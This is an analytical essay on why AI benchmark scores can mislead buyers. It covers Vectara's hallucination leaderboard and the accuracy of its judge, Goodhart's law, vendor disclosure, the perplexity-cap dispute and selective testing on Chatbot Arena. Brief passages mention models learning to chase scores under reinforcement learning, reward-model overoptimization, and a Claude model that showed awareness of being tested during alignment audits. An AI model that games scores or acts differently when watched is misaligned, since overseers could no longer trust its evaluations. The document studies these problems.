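The old leaderboard used about 1,000 short documents, mostly news stories. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) reports that their median length was about 217 words and that a quarter had 42 words or fewer. (RAG is retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system searches for documents and a model then answers from them.) By 2025 many models had such low hallucination rates that the leaderboard no longer separated them well, so Vectara replaced it.

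Rates rose sharply on the new articles, though not for every model:

| Model | Old articles, August 2025 | New articles, late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 2.9% | 3.3% (the lowest) |
| GPT-5 | 1.4% at high reasoning effort, 4.9% at minimal | over 10% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2.4% | over 10% |
| Grok 4 | 4.8% | over 10% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 14.3% | over 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | not listed (its predecessor, Sonnet 4: 4.5%) | over 10% |
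| Gemini 3 Pro | not listed (a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro: 2.6%) | 13.6% |

Developers have since replaced most of these models, but the comparison is still useful. On the old articles, GPT-5 at high effort had about half the hallucination rate of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap model. On the new ones, it had more than three times Flash-Lite's rate. A city that required a rate below 5% "on Vectara's leaderboard" could have accepted GPT-5 in August and rejected it in December, based on accurately quoted figures both times, without anyone changing the model.

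Vectara expected the rise and attributes it to newer, longer and more difficult articles. It found higher rates for longer texts and for more complex ones. This explanation is plausible, but Vectara also changed the prompt, so comparing the two tables does not isolate the effect of the articles. HHEM may also make more mistakes on a long technical manual than on a short news story, in which case some of the extra "hallucinations" could be accurate summaries. Vectara's announcement does not address this possibility and gives no accuracy figures for HHEM on the new articles.

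Most of the models with high rates are reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. They might be worse at sticking to a text, or they might draw correct conclusions that the article does not state, which the new prompt forbids. The difference would matter a good deal to a buyer, but the published rates do not show it.

High rates also help Vectara advertise its detection and correction tools, which it offers to readers at the end of the announcement. But the company had a good scientific reason to make the test harder, because a test on which nearly every leading model scores between 1% and 3% is not much use for choosing between them.

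### How few summaries separate the best scores

In August 2025, a version of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash had a hallucination rate of 0.7% on the old articles, or seven summaries out of 1,000. The standard error is √(0.007 × 0.993/1,000), or about 0.26 percentage points, which is more than a third of the rate.

Adding and subtracting two standard errors gives a range of about 0.2% to 1.2%. That method works poorly for such small counts because a rate can't fall below zero, so the uncertainty extends further above the estimate than below it. An exact binomial calculation gives about 0.3% to 1.4%. The true rate, as this judge would measure it on an unlimited supply of similar articles, could therefore be double the advertised one.

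Press reports have emphasized smaller differences. TechRadar's headline *Tests reveal that ChatGPT-5 hallucinates less than GPT-4o did* is based on rates of 1.4% and 1.49%. If the test had 1,006 documents, the number given on Vectara's leaderboard page, these rates correspond to 14 and 15 summaries, a difference of one.

Even the number of documents is not quite certain. According to the old leaderboard's description on GitHub, Vectara calculated the rates on the 831 documents that every model had summarised. But TechRadar reports a rate of 0.795% for one OpenAI model, which matches 8 out of 1,006 but no whole number out of 831. One of the descriptions was probably out of date. The discrepancy does little harm to the leaderboard, but an auditor who tried to reproduce the figures would notice it immediately.

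The new test has much less sampling error. For a rate of 3.3% on 7,731 articles, the standard error is 0.2 points, so the range is roughly 2.9% to 3.7%. But a larger sample reduces only the error that comes from the choice of articles. If the judge misses half of all hallucinations, it will still miss about half of them in a larger sample, and the range will be centered on the wrong rate.

### The same summaries under a new judge

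Vectara has changed its judge over the years, which makes it possible to see how much the judge affects the scores. In Vectara's November 2023 table, which used the first version of HHEM, GPT-4 had a hallucination rate of 3.0% and Meta's Llama 2 7B had 5.6%. In the August 2025 table, which used HHEM-2.1, GPT-4's rate was 40% lower, at 1.8%, and Llama 2 7B's had doubled to 11.3%. Each model's average summary length is the same in both tables, so Vectara apparently kept the old summaries and rescored them with the new judge.

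This can affect sales claims, as Intel's marketing shows. *Vectara*, a testimonial page on Intel's website, says that Intel's Neural-Chat-7B model "has set a new benchmark" on the leaderboard. The page supports this claim by describing HHEM as the leading hallucination detector on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, with over 120,000 downloads. Download counts don't measure a judge's accuracy, however. In the Intel article, Neural Chat had ranked just ahead of GPT-4. By August 2025, the leaderboard had reversed their order, listing a hallucination rate of 2.6% for version 3.3 of Neural Chat and 1.8% for GPT-4.

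Intel may have quoted the table correctly at the time, but the claim that a small Intel model hallucinated less than GPT-4 depended on which version of another company's classifier was used to score the summaries.

### How often the judge agrees with people

Vectara argues that an automated judge is more practical than human evaluation, which is out of date soon after publication because developers keep releasing and changing models. A classifier can evaluate a new model's summaries at once, and other people can use it on their own. Vectara also argues that detecting hallucinations is much easier than building a model that never produces any. It says these arguments hold as long as the judge's verdicts are highly correlated with those of human raters.

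Tamber and colleagues, most of whom worked at Vectara, tested that condition for HHEM-2.1-Open, the free version of the judge. They ran it and other detectors on four collections of summaries that people had already checked. The scores below are balanced accuracies for judging each summary as a whole, as the leaderboard does. Guessing would score 50%.

| Test set | Who wrote the summaries | HHEM-2.1-Open | Best detector tested |
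|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact | Models from before ChatGPT | 76.6% | 82.6% |
| TofuEval (meetings) | Early chat models | 69.4% | 83.4% |
| RAGTruth (summaries) | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral | 64.4% | 85.1% |
| FaithBench | Ten newer models, including GPT-4o | 52.6% | 68.8% |

HHEM-2.1-Open does best on the oldest summaries, which are the least like those it scores on a leaderboard of current models. Its score on RAGTruth is also disappointing given that Vectara used RAGTruth's training data to train it. However, it is the smallest model in the comparison, with 110 million parameters, and it did better than several much larger ones. The best results in the table come from general-purpose language models, which cost more to run.

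*FaithBench* (2024), which several Vectara researchers helped to create, contains only hard cases. The team took 75 articles from the old leaderboard on which automatic detectors had often disagreed, and had annotators, most of them experts in hallucination detection, label ten summaries of each. The team reasoned that detectors could already catch obvious hallucinations, so human time was better spent on difficult ones. HHEM-2.1-Open was among the detectors whose disagreements decided which articles went in, so the selection probably lowered its score. The 52.6% figure therefore shows that the judge is close to useless on cases where judges disagree, but does not show how it performs on the leaderboard as a whole.

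The leaderboard actually uses the commercial version of HHEM-2.1, which may also be a better judge than the free version. Vectara says the free version "may produce slightly different results". Tamber and colleagues, some of whom worked at Vectara, contradict this account by writing that the leaderboard relied on the free version. The first version of *FaithBench* found the commercial judge only slightly better, at 55.7% to 51.4%, though Vectara may have improved it since.

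Wizwand's *Answer-level hallucination detection on RAGTruth ++*, a page that collects benchmark results, lists a Vectara detector with a precision of 100% and a recall of 26.9% in March 2026. Everything the detector flagged was a real hallucination, but it missed nearly three-quarters of the hallucinations. Another detector on the page found 71.8% of them with a precision of 84.5%. The page does not give the version of Vectara's detector, so this is weak evidence about the current leaderboard. Still, a judge with this precision and recall would understate the hallucination rate of every model on a leaderboard.

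Human labels are also imperfect. FaithBench's annotators sorted problems into "unwanted", "benign" and "questionable" hallucinations. Unwanted ones contradict the article or have no support in it. Benign ones are absent from the article but true, such as when an article mentions Lyon and the summary adds that Lyon is in France. Annotators often disagreed about the benign and questionable cases, and Tamber and colleagues found that some labels were wrong.

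The hallucination rate depends heavily on what counts as a hallucination. In Tamber and colleagues' tally of the 750 summaries, 396 contained unwanted hallucinations, or 53%. Including the benign and questionable ones brings the total to 547, or 73%. Both rates are high because the articles are hard, but the 20-point gap comes entirely from the definition. A hospital might want to count every addition, even a correct one that a newsroom might accept. Vectara's standard is closer to the hospital's, since the leaderboard's prompt forbids outside knowledge.

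### A judge with worked examples

Tamber and colleagues also built a better judge, FaithJudge, which is a general-purpose language model. When it judges a summary, its prompt includes other models' summaries of the same article, the hallucinations that people found in them, the relevant passages of the article and the human labels.

Running on OpenAI's o3-mini, FaithJudge reached a balanced accuracy of 84.0% on FaithBench, compared with 68.8% at best for the same model without the examples. FaithJudge caught 322 of the 396 summaries with unwanted hallucinations, a sensitivity of 81%, and cleared 176 of the 203 sound ones, a specificity of 87%. Adding more examples to the prompt made it better at catching hallucinations but slightly increased false alarms.

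The researchers tested whether judges favour models from their own company by comparing the rankings produced by three judges, from OpenAI, Google and Meta. The OpenAI and Meta judges both ranked Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash first, and Gemini 2.0 Flash as a judge ranked the OpenAI model first and itself second. This is limited evidence against such a bias.

FaithJudge's rates are far higher than the old leaderboard's. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) gives o3-mini at high effort a rate of 12.52%, compared with 0.8% on the old leaderboard, and GPT-4o a rate of 15.85%, compared with 1.5%. Some unknown part of the difference comes from harder test material and some from a more accurate judge, so the gap doesn't show how many hallucinations the old leaderboard missed. FaithJudge's test set includes FaithBench's hard articles and adds tasks such as answering questions and describing a business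 from a table of data. For those added tasks, the researchers dropped every source on which no model had hallucinated.

FaithJudge also needs human labels for summaries of the same articles used in the test. A city could not use it on its own leases without first paying people to label many summaries of those leases.

### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

If the judge's error rates are known, simple arithmetic can correct the published figure. Suppose a share *t* of summaries really contain hallucinations. The judge catches some of these, in proportion to its sensitivity. It also flags some of the sound summaries by mistake, in proportion to 1 − specificity. The rate it reports is therefore

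observed rate = sensitivity × *t* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *t*)

and solving for *t* gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. The table below applies it to the best score on the new leaderboard, 3.3%. The sensitivities and specificities are illustrative, since nobody has published the actual values for the current judge on these articles.

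| Per 1,000 summaries | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Specificity | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Summaries the judge flags | 33 | 33 |
| Real hallucinations among them | 3 | 24 |
| False alarms among them | 30 | 9 |
| Hallucinations the judge misses | 2 | 55 |
| True hallucination rate | 0.5% | 7.9% |

The measured hallucination rate is 3.3% with both judges, but the true rates differ by a factor of about 15. With Judge A, most of the flagged summaries contain no hallucinations, and the model's true rate is much lower than 3.3%. With Judge B, the true rate is more than twice the measured one. Both judges are realistic, since their balanced accuracies (78.5% for Judge A and 64.5% for Judge B) are close to what HHEM-2.1-Open achieved on AggreFact and RAGTruth.

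The denominator of the correction formula, sensitivity + specificity − 1, equals twice the balanced accuracy minus 1. It is about 0.53 for a balanced accuracy of 76.6% and about 0.05 for 52.6%. At 52.6%, a change of 0.1 percentage points in the observed rate moves the corrected rate by about 2 points. The correction is therefore almost worthless for a judge that barely beats guessing, however many articles the judge marks.

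If the judge flags only 0.7% of a model's summaries, it can't be wrongly flagging much more than 0.7% of the sound ones, so its specificity for that model must be at least about 99.3%. False alarms are then a minor problem in absolute terms, and the main uncertainty is how many hallucinations the judge misses. If it raised no false alarms and had a balanced accuracy of 64.4%, its sensitivity would be about 0.29, and an observed rate of 0.7% would mean a true rate of about 2.4%.

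The error rates used in the formula have to come from the same kind of text as the score, so rates from one study may not apply to another test. For example, FaithJudge wrongly flagged 13.3% of sound summaries on FaithBench. If it did the same on its whole leaderboard, no model could be expected to score much below 13.3%, even with flawless output. Yet o3-mini scored 12.52% and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 6.26%, so FaithJudge must raise fewer false alarms on the rest of the material than on FaithBench's hard articles.

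### Whether the ranking survives

A leaderboard could still rank models correctly, apart from chance, even if its hallucination rates were wrong. If the judge did better than guessing and had the same sensitivity and specificity for every model, a model that hallucinated more would still tend to get a higher measured rate. That might be enough for buyers who mostly need to know which model is better.

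The judge's sensitivity can differ between models because they make different kinds of mistakes. Suppose two models both hallucinate in 5% of summaries and the judge has a specificity of 0.99 for both. If the judge catches 60% of the first model's errors, which are crude, and 30% of the second's, which are subtle, the first will score 3.95% and the second 2.45%. Tamber and colleagues suggest that current models may produce more nuanced hallucinations that are harder to identify than those of older models. If so, some of the progress on such leaderboards may come from errors that the judge no longer detects.

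They also compared rankings of ten models, which form 45 pairs. The order on Vectara's existing leaderboard disagreed with the human labels on FaithBench for 16 pairs, and FaithJudge's order disagreed for 6. A random order would disagree for about 22 or 23, so the existing leaderboard contained some information about these ten models, but it misordered more than a third of the pairs. The comparison is somewhat harsh because the human ranking came from the 75 hard articles and counted benign additions as hallucinations.

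A model's leaderboard rank is not enough to show that it meets a numerical limit in a contract. A limit such as "no more than 5% of summaries may contain unsupported statements" applies to the true rate, and the top-ranked model's true rate can still be above 5%.

A buyer or auditor with access to the summaries could estimate the true hallucination rate without checking all of them. In an invented example, the judge flags 255 of 7,731 summaries, a rate of 3.3%. Human readers check all 255 and confirm that 165 contain hallucinations. They then check a random 500 of the 7,476 summaries that passed and find hallucinations in 20, or 4%, which implies about 299 such summaries among all that passed. The estimated true rate is (165 + 299)/7,731, or 6.0%, with a range of about 4.3% to 7.7%. The readers check 755 summaries in total, which is a realistic amount of work. Most of the summaries with hallucinations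 passed the judge, so a vendor who rechecked only the flagged ones would lower the reported rate to 2.1%, further from the true rate.

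## Why a score that decides sales can lose its meaning

A vendor whose hallucination rate helps decide who wins a contract has good reason to recheck only the summaries that count against it, and it can do so without lying. Economists and social scientists described this problem decades before anyone sold a language model. Some of those economists also worked out when buyers can trust a seller's own figures.

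### Goodhart's law, Campbell's law and four mechanisms

Central banks had noticed stable statistical relationships involving the money supply and tried to use them to steer the economy. In 1975, Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, wrote that any such regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *Embedded Agency* (2019) quotes him in a discussion of how AI systems pursue goals. The popular version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", came later and is more sweeping. Goodhart's wording fits benchmarks well. Researchers may have found that models with high scores were also more useful, but they found it when few sales depended on the scores, and the relationship may not hold once many do.

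The psychologist Donald Campbell made a similar claim about social statistics such as school test results. The more people use a number to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the work it was meant to monitor. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) credits Campbell with noticing the problem first, although the Campbell text it cites appeared four years after Goodhart's. Campbell's law adds a second harm, which is damage to the work being measured. Schools that teach to the test get less informative results and may also teach worse.

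Neither law explains how the failure happens. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

Regressional Goodhart needs only an imperfect measure. Suppose a city receives bids whose true accuracies average 88%, with a standard deviation of 2 points, and the test adds random error with a standard deviation of 1 point. The variance of the scores is 4 + 1 = 5, and real differences in quality account for four-fifths of it. If true accuracy and error are both normally distributed, the city should expect a bid's true accuracy to be only four-fifths as far from the average as its score, so the true accuracy of a bid that scores 93% is probably closer to 92%. *Embedded Agency* considers this the easiest variant to deal with, because a calculation like this corrects it. *Some Comments on "Goodhart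 Taxonomy"* questions whether it belongs under Goodhart's law, since the law suggests something going unexpectedly wrong and this is ordinary error.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when buyers push a measure beyond the range in which it was informative. A city might find that tools with lower hallucination rates also write better summaries, at least for rates between 2% and 15%. If it then demands a rate below 0.5%, the only tools that comply might be ones that write two cautious sentences about each lease. *Embedded Agency* compares this to extrapolation and says it is harder to anticipate because the behaviour changes sharply.

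The damage depends on how large the gap between score and quality can get. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that the outcome depends on the tail of that gap's distribution. In the weak form of the law, optimising the measure further does nothing for the real goal, and in the strong form it does harm. The law is more likely to hold when the tail is long, meaning that very large gaps are rare but not negligible. In a tender, a long tail would mean that a few bidders had found tricks worth 20 points, and a city that picked the highest score would mostly be selecting for tricks rather than quality.

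In the causal variant, buyers reward something that accompanies quality but does not produce it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Informative answers tend to be longer, so an automatic grader may learn to score longer answers higher, and choosing answers by those scores then yields longer answers that are no better. An agency could make the same mistake by awarding points for page count after noticing that its best contractors had the longest test reports.

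In adversarial Goodhart, someone games the measure on purpose. A bidder could detect questions in the LeaseCheck format and send them to a larger model than customers will get. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) restates this variant as adversaries gaming the chosen proxy. A buyer can use statistical corrections for the regressional variant, but they don't work against a bidder who can adapt to them.

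### The best of ten equal models

A score can be too high without gaming or any change to the model. Suppose the developer of the lease model tries ten variants, with different prompts and settings, that all have the same true accuracy. Each variant's score has a standard error of one point, and the developer publishes the highest. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the average overstatement, in standard errors, for the best of n variants is

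n × ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ is its cumulative probability.

| Equal variants tested | Average overstatement of the best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 20 | 1.87 |
| 100 | 2.51 |

With ten variants, the best score is more than two points too high about 21% of the time, so the usual 95% interval around it misses the true accuracy about one time in five instead of one in twenty.

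The effect is larger on a small test. LeaseCheck has 200 questions, so at a true accuracy of 89% the standard error is 2.2 points, and the best of ten variants would score about 92.4% on average. That score would meet the city's 90% requirement, although the model's true accuracy does not. In practice, all ten variants answer the same questions, so their errors are partly correlated, which reduces the effect. If the correlation is ρ, the overstatement is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). With a correlation of 0.5, the published score would average 91.4%, still above the requirement.

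Trying variants is also how developers improve their products. If the true accuracies of the ten variants had a standard deviation of 2 points and the standard error were 1 point, the winner would be about 2.75 points better than the average variant, and its score would overstate its accuracy by only 0.7 points. A developer can correct for this by testing the winner once more on new questions and publishing the second score. A buyer who sees only the winning score can't tell whether the developer did this or how many variants there were. Researchers have documented developers privately testing multiple variants on public leaderboards.

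### Rewarding the task that someone measures

In a model Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published in 1991, an employee has several tasks, the employer can measure only some of them, and effort on one makes effort on the others harder. A stronger reward for the measured tasks then draws effort away from the rest, even if the measurements are accurate.

A simplified version shows how this could happen to a vendor. Let *a* be the vendor's effort to lower its hallucination rate and *b* its effort to make summaries complete. Each unit of *a* earns *r* in sales through a better score, and each unit of *b* earns 1 from customers who eventually notice the quality. The same engineers do both, so the total cost is a²/2 + b²/2 + ab/2. The vendor increases each kind of effort until its marginal cost equals its reward:

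r = a + b/2 and 1 = b + a/2

which gives a = (4r − 2)/3 and b = (4 − 2r)/3.

| Reward for the score, *r* | Effort on the hallucination rate, *a* | Effort on completeness, *b* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 1.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |

In this example, doubling the reward for a low hallucination rate triples the effort on lowering the rate and ends all effort on completeness. The reported rate can still be accurate. Holmström and Milgrom concluded that an employer may do better to weaken the reward for the measured task, or even to pay a flat wage. In procurement, that would mean using a score as a minimum requirement and giving no credit for exceeding it.

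A real vendor has easy ways to lower its rate that make its model less useful. For example, it can instruct the model to decline difficult documents, because a rate like Vectara's excludes declined documents. The city would then have to read its hardest leases itself.

Copying is harder to spot, because a model could copy the first fifth of each lease word for word, omit the rest, and still meet Vectara's length limit. Neither tactic is necessarily dishonest, and a hospital may well prefer a tool that declines when in doubt and keeps to the original wording. The problem arises when a buyer takes the lower rate as evidence that the model is better in general.

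### When sellers' disclosures are informative

Milgrom also helped develop the main theory in favour of trusting sellers. In 1981, Milgrom and Sanford Grossman separately showed that sellers may reveal their quality without a law requiring it. Suppose five vendors know that their accuracies are 95%, 90%, 85%, 80% and 75%. They can stay silent but cannot lie. If all stay silent, buyers assume the average, 85%, so the two best vendors gain by publishing. The remaining three average 80%, so the vendor with 85% publishes too. The last two average 77.5%, so the vendor with 80% also publishes. Buyers can then infer that the silent vendor is the worst.

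This works only if buyers know that each vendor has a result. Suppose there are ten vendors, two at each level of accuracy, and one of each pair has never run the test. The tested vendors at 95%, 90% and 85% publish. That leaves five untested vendors, who average 85%, and two tested ones, at 80% and 75%. Together these seven average 82.9%, which is higher than the score either tested vendor could publish, so both stay silent and buyers overestimate them.

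AI sales often resemble the second example. A city that sees no LeaseCheck score in a bid can't tell whether the vendor did badly or never ran the test, and a reseller may honestly have no results for its own product. There are also so many benchmarks (Reuel and colleagues collected 635) that a vendor can publish its few good scores without any missing score looking suspicious. The theory fits best when a large developer launches a flagship model and everyone expects results on a handful of well-known tests. A buyer can create similar conditions by naming one test and its settings in the tender and treating a missing result as a failure.

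The theory also assumes that sellers cannot lie. Penalties can make that roughly true if the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty exceeds the gain from lying. If a vendor would make $200,000 from a false score and has a 5% chance of being caught, the penalty has to exceed $4 million. At a 50% chance, it has to exceed only $400,000. Reputation works in a similar way for companies that want repeat business. But detection is unlikely because few outsiders rerun vendors' tests. Penalties for false statements also do little about misleading true ones, such as "92% on LeaseCheck" when that was the best of ten scores. A warranty for performance on the buyer's own documents handles this problem better, because a vendor with a weak product would expect to have to pay out.

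### *The Benchmark Ceiling* and regulators' reliance on scores

Even a score that a vendor cannot fake helps only if the test still measures something. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, argue that benchmarks wear out, and that regulators who use them implicitly presume that they have not. Their model is

score = quality + bias + noise / validity

Bias means predictable gaps between score and quality, such as when a developer has trained on the test questions. As validity falls, noise grows, so a regulator learns less from the same score. A question adds more to validity the closer its difficulty is to the ability of the best current models and the less developers have been exposed to it. Questions that every leading model gets right add almost nothing. Replacing them requires scarce experts, and because everyone benefits from a good test, no private company has enough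 reason to pay for one.

Esposito and Zhang also give companies a choice like the one in the multitask model. Companies can invest in real quality, in tuning for the benchmark, or in influencing which questions it contains. The incentive to influence the test grows as more depends on the score. This influence matters for compliance because a company that can help decide which failures the test ignores doesn't need to alter any results.

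The argument is persuasive about rankings of leading models but weaker about compliance. Esposito and Zhang list the EU AI Act among the frameworks that depend "at some level" on valid benchmarks. That fits the Act's rules for classifying general-purpose models better than its accuracy requirement for high-risk systems, which doesn't oblige anyone to use a benchmark. They also define validity in terms of telling the best models apart. If every model could find the end date of a lease, a test of that skill would have almost no validity by that definition. But it could still show a city that a product can do the task, provided that developers had not trained on the questions.

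Their pay data come from micro1, a platform that supplies professionals for AI training and evaluation. The pay premium there was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest. This supports the claim that hard questions are expensive to write, but it doesn't measure how much validity any benchmark has lost. Esposito and Zhang recommend keeping live questions secret while publishing how the test's makers write them, choose experts, check for contamination and retire old questions. Complete openness would help others reproduce a result, but it would also help developers tune for the test.

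### The dispute over perplexity

A current dispute between two AI developers concerns a measure that might decide more than sales. On 22 November 2026, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed that developers use perplexity to compare their models and inform shared safety standards. Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns from a very large body of data. If the model gives the correct tokens in a test text the probabilities p₁ to p_N, then

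loss = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + … + ln p_N), and perplexity = e^loss

Lower values are better. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4.

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, took up the idea eight days later in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which argues for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal does not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules.

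Perplexity has advantages over ordinary benchmarks. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) observes that it has held up remarkably well while many benchmarks became obsolete. Developers can also measure it before the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, which teaches a model to solve problems and act as an assistant by rewarding good results.

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied on 4 December. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, called loss an excellent research tool but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) describes them in detail. One is that loss misses whatever a model gains from reinforcement learning:

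| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A rule barring models with a loss below 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. The capability scores come from Anthropic's internal version of an index that combines many benchmarks, so they are one developer's figures about a competitor's models.

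Kaplan also considers loss easy to game. Under a limit, as under the EU's rules on systemic risk, a developer could benefit from a worse score. It could change how it lowers the learning rate at the end of pretraining, add a second training objective, or let the format of the test text diverge from that of the training data. According to 机器之心, Kaplan argues that such changes could worsen the measured loss without weakening the finished model. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设"限速牌"，Anthropic回应* (2026) reports Kaplan's view that avoiding the limit this way would cost almost nothing. This would be adversarial Goodhart, but it is so far only a prediction, since Kaplan does not accuse any developer of doing it.

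The remaining objection, which follows the logic of the multitask model, is that developers will put more effort into reinforcement learning if a limit covers only pretraining. Kaplan sees a greater risk there that models will learn to chase scores. He cites automated alignment audits of four recent Claude models, which found fewer problems the stronger a model's pretraining was, with scores falling from 3.19 to 2.67. Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary, partly because the model with the best result also showed the most awareness that it was being tested.

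It is uncertain how much a cap on perplexity would slow progress. Ivanov estimated in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that reasoning models with published weights improved about half as fast at a fixed perplexity as the best such models did overall, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. If this result applies to closed models, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress, but Ivanov doubts that we can assume it does. Developers under a cap would also have more reason to improve the rest of training than the developers in Ivanov's data had.

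Comparing companies' scores would be difficult even if they were all honest. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that scores depend on the test data and on the tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. If two models have the same total loss of 8 on a sentence, but one divides it into 10 tokens and the other into 8, their average losses per token are 0.8 and 1.0, and their perplexities are 2.2 and 2.7. Mowshowitz still finds the measure useful for following one company's progress, and calls on Anthropic and Google to publish their own scores.

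Anthropic published its loss figures four days after that appeal. Disclosure theory would predict some pressure to do so, since OpenAI had already published and observers had good reason to think that Anthropic had the numbers. But Pachocki acknowledged that publishing gave competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, whereas the simplest version of the theory assumes that disclosure has no downside.

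Kaplan proposes instead tracking loss together with the finished model's capabilities, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. According to 机器之心, Kaplan considers a capability index harder to manipulate downwards because a developer would have to make its product worse or lie about the results. That reasoning applies when a developer wants a low score, but a vendor who wants a high benchmark score to win a contract can tune for the test without making the product worse for anyone. A vendor can also publish the best of ten scores and pay only for the computing time.

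## Evidence that developers select and tune for reported scores

A reported score can be too high because the developer cheated, made permitted choices that favoured the score, or was lucky. Telling these causes apart requires evidence beyond the score itself, such as records of unpublished tests or a second run. Researchers have found a good deal of selection and tuning but little proof of cheating, and some outside reruns have come close to the developer's own figure.

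### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard run by LMArena. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The votes become scores that work like chess ratings. If one model's score is *d* points above another's, voters should prefer it with probability 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)), so a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time and a 10-point lead about 51%. Visitors keep asking new questions, which should make the leaderboard hard to game.

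In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) audited Arena using about 2 million contests between 243 models. They also collected some 5,800 live contests from January to March 2025 to look for unreleased models. Meta was testing 27 private variants shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google was testing 10. Meta had 43 if Arena's image leaderboard is included, while academic laboratories had none. Developers could keep these scores private and publish only the score of the version they chose.

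LMArena and its critics disagree about how much a developer gains this way. Singh and colleagues simulated the gain but report it inconsistently, as about 50 points from testing 20 variants in the main text and about 100 points from testing 10 in a summary box. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the result depends on how much the simulated variants differ, which the researchers chose arbitrarily. LMArena's own estimate is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. Luck alone would produce roughly the same gain, because the standard error of a score with 3,000 votes is about 6 points, and the best of 50 equally good models would score on average 2.25 standard errors too high, or about 14 points.

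The simulated variants also differ in quality, so part of the larger gain is real. A developer who picks the best of 20 gets a model that voters like more. LMArena considers this a good thing, and it is good for a buyer who wants what Arena's voters want.

Singh and colleagues also tried multiple submissions on the real leaderboard. They entered two identical copies of a small model, Aya-Vision-8B, without telling LMArena they were identical. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four models between them. LMArena replied, correctly, that the error bars overlap, since the standard error of the difference is about 15 points. But a developer who can choose which copy to publish can get a better rank from that noise alone. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. That gap is a little over two standard errors, so luck is a less likely explanation.

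New votes should gradually remove the luck. If a variant had 3,000 votes when its developer picked it, 3,000 votes after release would halve the overstatement, and 27,000 would reduce it to a tenth of its original size. However, a launch announcement quotes the score from the first day. LMArena said it would mark scores as "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in, but only if more than ten models had been in private testing at once.

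Singh and colleagues showed that Meta had 27 private variants to choose from, but they could not see the variants' scores and did not show that Meta picked the highest-scoring one. Developers normally have several candidate models and must choose one. LMArena says that it published its testing policy in March 2024 and that any developer can test as many variants as capacity allows. It also says it tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI. Singh and colleagues disclose that Cohere employs several of them and competes on the leaderboard, and they say that Cohere first tested models privately for their experiments.

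### The Llama 4 version that Meta did not release

In its launch announcement of 5 April, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), Meta credits Llama 4 Maverick with a "best-in-class performance to cost ratio" and, in the same sentence, attributes an LMArena score of 1417 to "an experimental chat version". According to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025), that version ranked second and Meta had optimised it for conversation. Customers could download only the standard version. The Decoder (2025) reported that the standard version ranked 32nd by 12 April, although the differences between models were often marginal.

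LMArena said Meta "should have made it clearer" that the model was customised, and changed its rules. A Meta spokesperson said the company experiments with "all types of custom variants". The Verge notes that Meta had not explicitly broken LMArena's rules. LMArena later wrote that it had always published results only for publicly available models, which is hard to reconcile with the customised model's published score of 1417.

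Meta clearly knew that the two versions differed, because its announcement mentioned the experimental one. It is harder to establish whether Meta meant to mislead anyone. Careful readers could find the disclosure, but the "performance to cost" claim combined the experimental version's score with the other version's price. A city that copied the 1417 score into its compliance file would have made the same mistake as the city that credited a reseller's product with 92%.

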